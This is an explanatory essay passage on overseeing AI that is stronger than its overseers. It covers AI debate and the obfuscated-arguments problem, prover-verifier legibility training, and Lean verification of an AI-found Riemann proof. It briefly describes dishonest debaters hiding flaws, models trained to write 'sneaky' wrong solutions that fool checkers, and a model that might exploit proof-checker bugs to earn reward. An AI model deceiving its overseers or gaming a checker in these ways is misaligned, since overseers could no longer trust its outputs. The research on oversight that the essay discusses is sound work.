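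Neither result shows that people can catch up. Four players is a very small sample, and grandmasters are still much weaker than AlphaZero. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because everyone already accepts that AlphaZero's judgement is better than a grandmaster's. An overseer learning a new idea about medicine or business from an AI would first have to find out whether the idea was true.

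## Approving work the overseer can check but not follow

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends an unusual design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. Rejecting one design may do little harm, but an overseer who always rejects what they don't understand ends up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

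Approving a design and waiting for results has the same dangers as an outcome reward. But the overseer may be able to check the design without following the argument for it. They could ask a second AI to attack the argument, or ask for a version simple enough for a weaker checker. For some claims, they could require a proof that a machine can check. In each case they have to spend extra resources on the check and trust something other than their own understanding.

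### Two AIs in front of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue before a human judge. Both AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In the paper's example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports, but can weigh each objection once an AI raises it.

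The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose an AI states how many primes there are up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many of them fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After 30 splits only one number is left, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a billion numbers.

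Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks an answer without a debate can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games and is probably much larger than NP. The researchers call this only an analogy, since real debaters and judges make mistakes.

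Debate puts no limit on how either AI reasons, which makes it appealing to a developer who has to answer Dai. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would be about as strong as unrestricted AI. The finished system can also answer without holding a debate, so the extra work comes during training, where a model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts so that people don't have to hear every case. The developer has to trust that the judge can recognise the truth after hearing both sides, and that the two AIs are well enough matched to catch each other's false claims.

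### A flaw neither side can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way for a dishonest debater to win a debate. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither side knows where. If the argument has 100 steps and one is false, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of picking the false step. Any other step they attack will be sound, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

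Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

1. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check.

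The estimator can now give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct, without finding the mistake. As with Dewey's long chains of endorsed steps, the whole argument then has only about a 37% chance of holding. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising the estimator's probability for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole argument holds from 37% to 90%. So the method should work better for claims that rest on several separate lines of evidence, such as a medical diagnosis, than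 for long chains in which every step has to be right. An argument for an accelerator design could be either kind.

### How well judges do

In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Having two debaters choose which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

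Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges did so 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

In these experiments the debaters could see something the judge couldn't, whereas the overseer of the accelerator can read the whole argument and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped a weak judge when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic and other questions where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed compared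 with letting the judge answer directly. The second result is more relevant to Dai's question and much less encouraging.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger AI grows, measuring ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings. With a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code. Even with debate, the overseer would be wrong nearly half the time, so it couldn't rely on debate alone to approve an accelerator.

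### Writing for a weaker checker

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a larger model for writing solutions that the verifier judged correct, but the solutions had to be right when the model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

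Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at checking the helpful solutions. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the researchers trained it for correct answers alone, a shortfall they called a legibility tax. Training for correct answers alone made the model harder to oversee, since people made nearly twice as many errors when they checked its most heavily optimised solutions.

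Losing half of an improvement would fail almost any standard of competitiveness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to produce correct answers, and a translator is trained to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker checker can verify, without changing the answer. The solver loses no accuracy, so the only additional work for the developer is training and running the translator.

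DeepSeek did something similar when it rewrote R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style. In both cases, the readable text may be very different from the reasoning that found the answer. This matters a great deal if the overseer wants to know what else the solver was trying to do, but not if they only need to know that the answer is right and the check is reliable. The translator also can't help when a solution has no version that a weaker checker could verify. Kirchner and colleagues' method also trains a model to deceive people as a by-product, since people became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on.

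### Proofs that a machine can check

Fatigue and persuasion don't affect a proof checker. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people usually leave the checking to a computer. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs, with its shared library, Mathlib.

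A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed rules, regardless of where the proof came from. If the proof passes, the theorem is equally true whether an AI found the proof by a lucky guess, by reasoning in vectors, or by a search too large to read. An overseer who wants true theorems therefore does not need to forbid any of these techniques. In mathematics, this largely undermines the second of the five premises, that the overseer disapproves of some techniques that would make the system stronger.

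The overseer may still have other reasons to forbid a technique. A model that earns reward for accepted proofs could learn to exploit bugs in the checker or attack other computers to get the answers. A correct proof doesn't show that the AI that found it is safe to use for anything else.

Someone also has to check that the theorem is the one people wanted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short Lean statement appears to be Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier would be worse, since an AI could prove it and seem to have solved a famous problem.

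In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reported on Xena that in about 38 of the 290, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about those papers. One of them claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

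Some statements are very long. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

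### What a proof leaves out

For the particle accelerator, an AI might prove that the beam never strays more than two millimetres from its path, provided that every magnet is within 0.01% of its intended strength. Engineers could accept this without following the proof, but they would have to measure the magnets and check that the equations in the proof describe real magnets and particles. The proof also wouldn't show that the accelerator is worth building, or rule out other effects of the design that nobody thought to mention in the statement it proves.

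In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending formal proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets that statement according to the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that nobody has models of people, biology or society good enough for such a proof to mean much. Both sides accept that a proof is only as reliable as its model, but they disagree about how good the models can become. For now, Dickson's view fits the evidence better outside narrow areas such as software and chip design.

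Formal proof is at least getting easier. According to Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also fully formulated its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean.

### Checking the Riemann proof

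The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that a certain function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof had about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files and came without a readable paper.

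Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four.

| Question | What could go wrong | How the community answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | The AI proves a different theorem | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
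| Does the code compile? | Part of the proof is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A changed definition or an extra assumption is hidden in the code | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

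People had written the formal statement before the AI found a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Apart from the definitions it relies on, the statement takes two lines of code, so people could concentrate on those two lines and leave the other 17 million to the checkers.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results of each check and explains how to repeat it. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Both ran on powerful machines, and repeating the full check requires about 100 gigabytes of memory. The checkers worked from a 61.6-gigabyte exported file that contained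 the proof but no executable code, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

The checkers must also be trustworthy. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Developers fixed one bug in the official kernel four hours after its discovery, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis reaches its finale"). Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to.

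Overseers can learn from Breitner's response. He first tried to build a checker that justified every step it took in a simpler logical system, but the extra bookkeeping made it impractically slow. His later checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The overhead of justifying each step grows with the amount of reasoning, whereas the proof about the checker only has to be done once, however many theorems it checks. This is much closer to what Christiano wanted, which was for the overhead to shrink towards zero as a share of the total.

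### A proof nobody yet understands

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, but understanding it will take far longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. An overseer who approved only what people understand might therefore have to wait years to approve a result that machines confirmed in a day.

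*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof. The second draft, which Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory but doesn't prove any of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those.

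The code soon became much shorter. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("Riemann proof code slashed by 99.5%") that volunteers first tried deleting lines the proof didn't use. This would have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines and builds on an ordinary computer in one or two hours. Another, with explanations for human readers, has about 300,000 lines.

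Rubinstein reports that the rewrite proves exactly the same theorems as the original and that six checkers accepted it after a run of about five hours, so nobody had to take its faithfulness on trust. A developer could use the same approach elsewhere in mathematics and software by letting an AI find a solution using any method, then having it simplify the solution for people while a machine confirms that each new version still works.

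People who only check a result don't gain the understanding that comes from studying it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. He doesn't claim to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding better ones. An overseer has a practical reason to agree, because understanding one idea can help them judge the AI's later proposals, including ones no machine can check.

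### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to have a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. People who write papers this way probably couldn't answer basic questions at the conference, and one of its main purposes is for researchers to learn from each other.

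The committee was also worried about the number of submissions. The previous two meetings each received about 800 papers, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but those who do may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

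STOC is prepared to reject a correct theorem because its authors can't explain it. This is a small drawback of requiring approval, since the theorem stays true and anyone can still use it. A company that rejected an AI's accelerator design for the same reason would have to do without the accelerator. The rule also tests only the author, who could study a finished proof well enough to give a good talk without knowing how the AI came up with it. The committee describes its new policies as experiments, and it will be useful to see how many papers fail on the talk alone.

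### Whether anything checkable is powerful enough

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on a huge and poorly understood world. For example, someone who reads a DNA sequence can't predict everything the resulting organism will do. He concluded that no output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, for instance by stopping everyone else from building it.

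Christiano answered in 2022 that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also argued that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions that people could check one at a time, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risks, so no single output would have to save the world.

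*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Checking is easy when the author has to supply evidence with the work, such as a formal proof, but it can be very hard when the overseer receives only the finished product and has to look for hidden flaws.

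The Riemann proof is strong evidence that people can check work far beyond what any of them had managed to produce. But it doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He added that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

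If he is right, checking may help a careless developer more than a careful one. Both can test whether a new training method improves a model's scores, and the careless developer will adopt it as soon as it does. The careful developer also wants to know whether the new model would behave well when nobody could correct it, and there is no comparable test for that. Some safety research is easy to check, though, which supports Christiano. For example, researchers can test a tool for finding hidden knowledge on models they have trained to hide something, as Mallen and colleagues did with their quirky models, because they know what the tool should find. If the tool finds nothing in a new frontier model, they can't tell whether the model is hiding nothing or the tool missed something.
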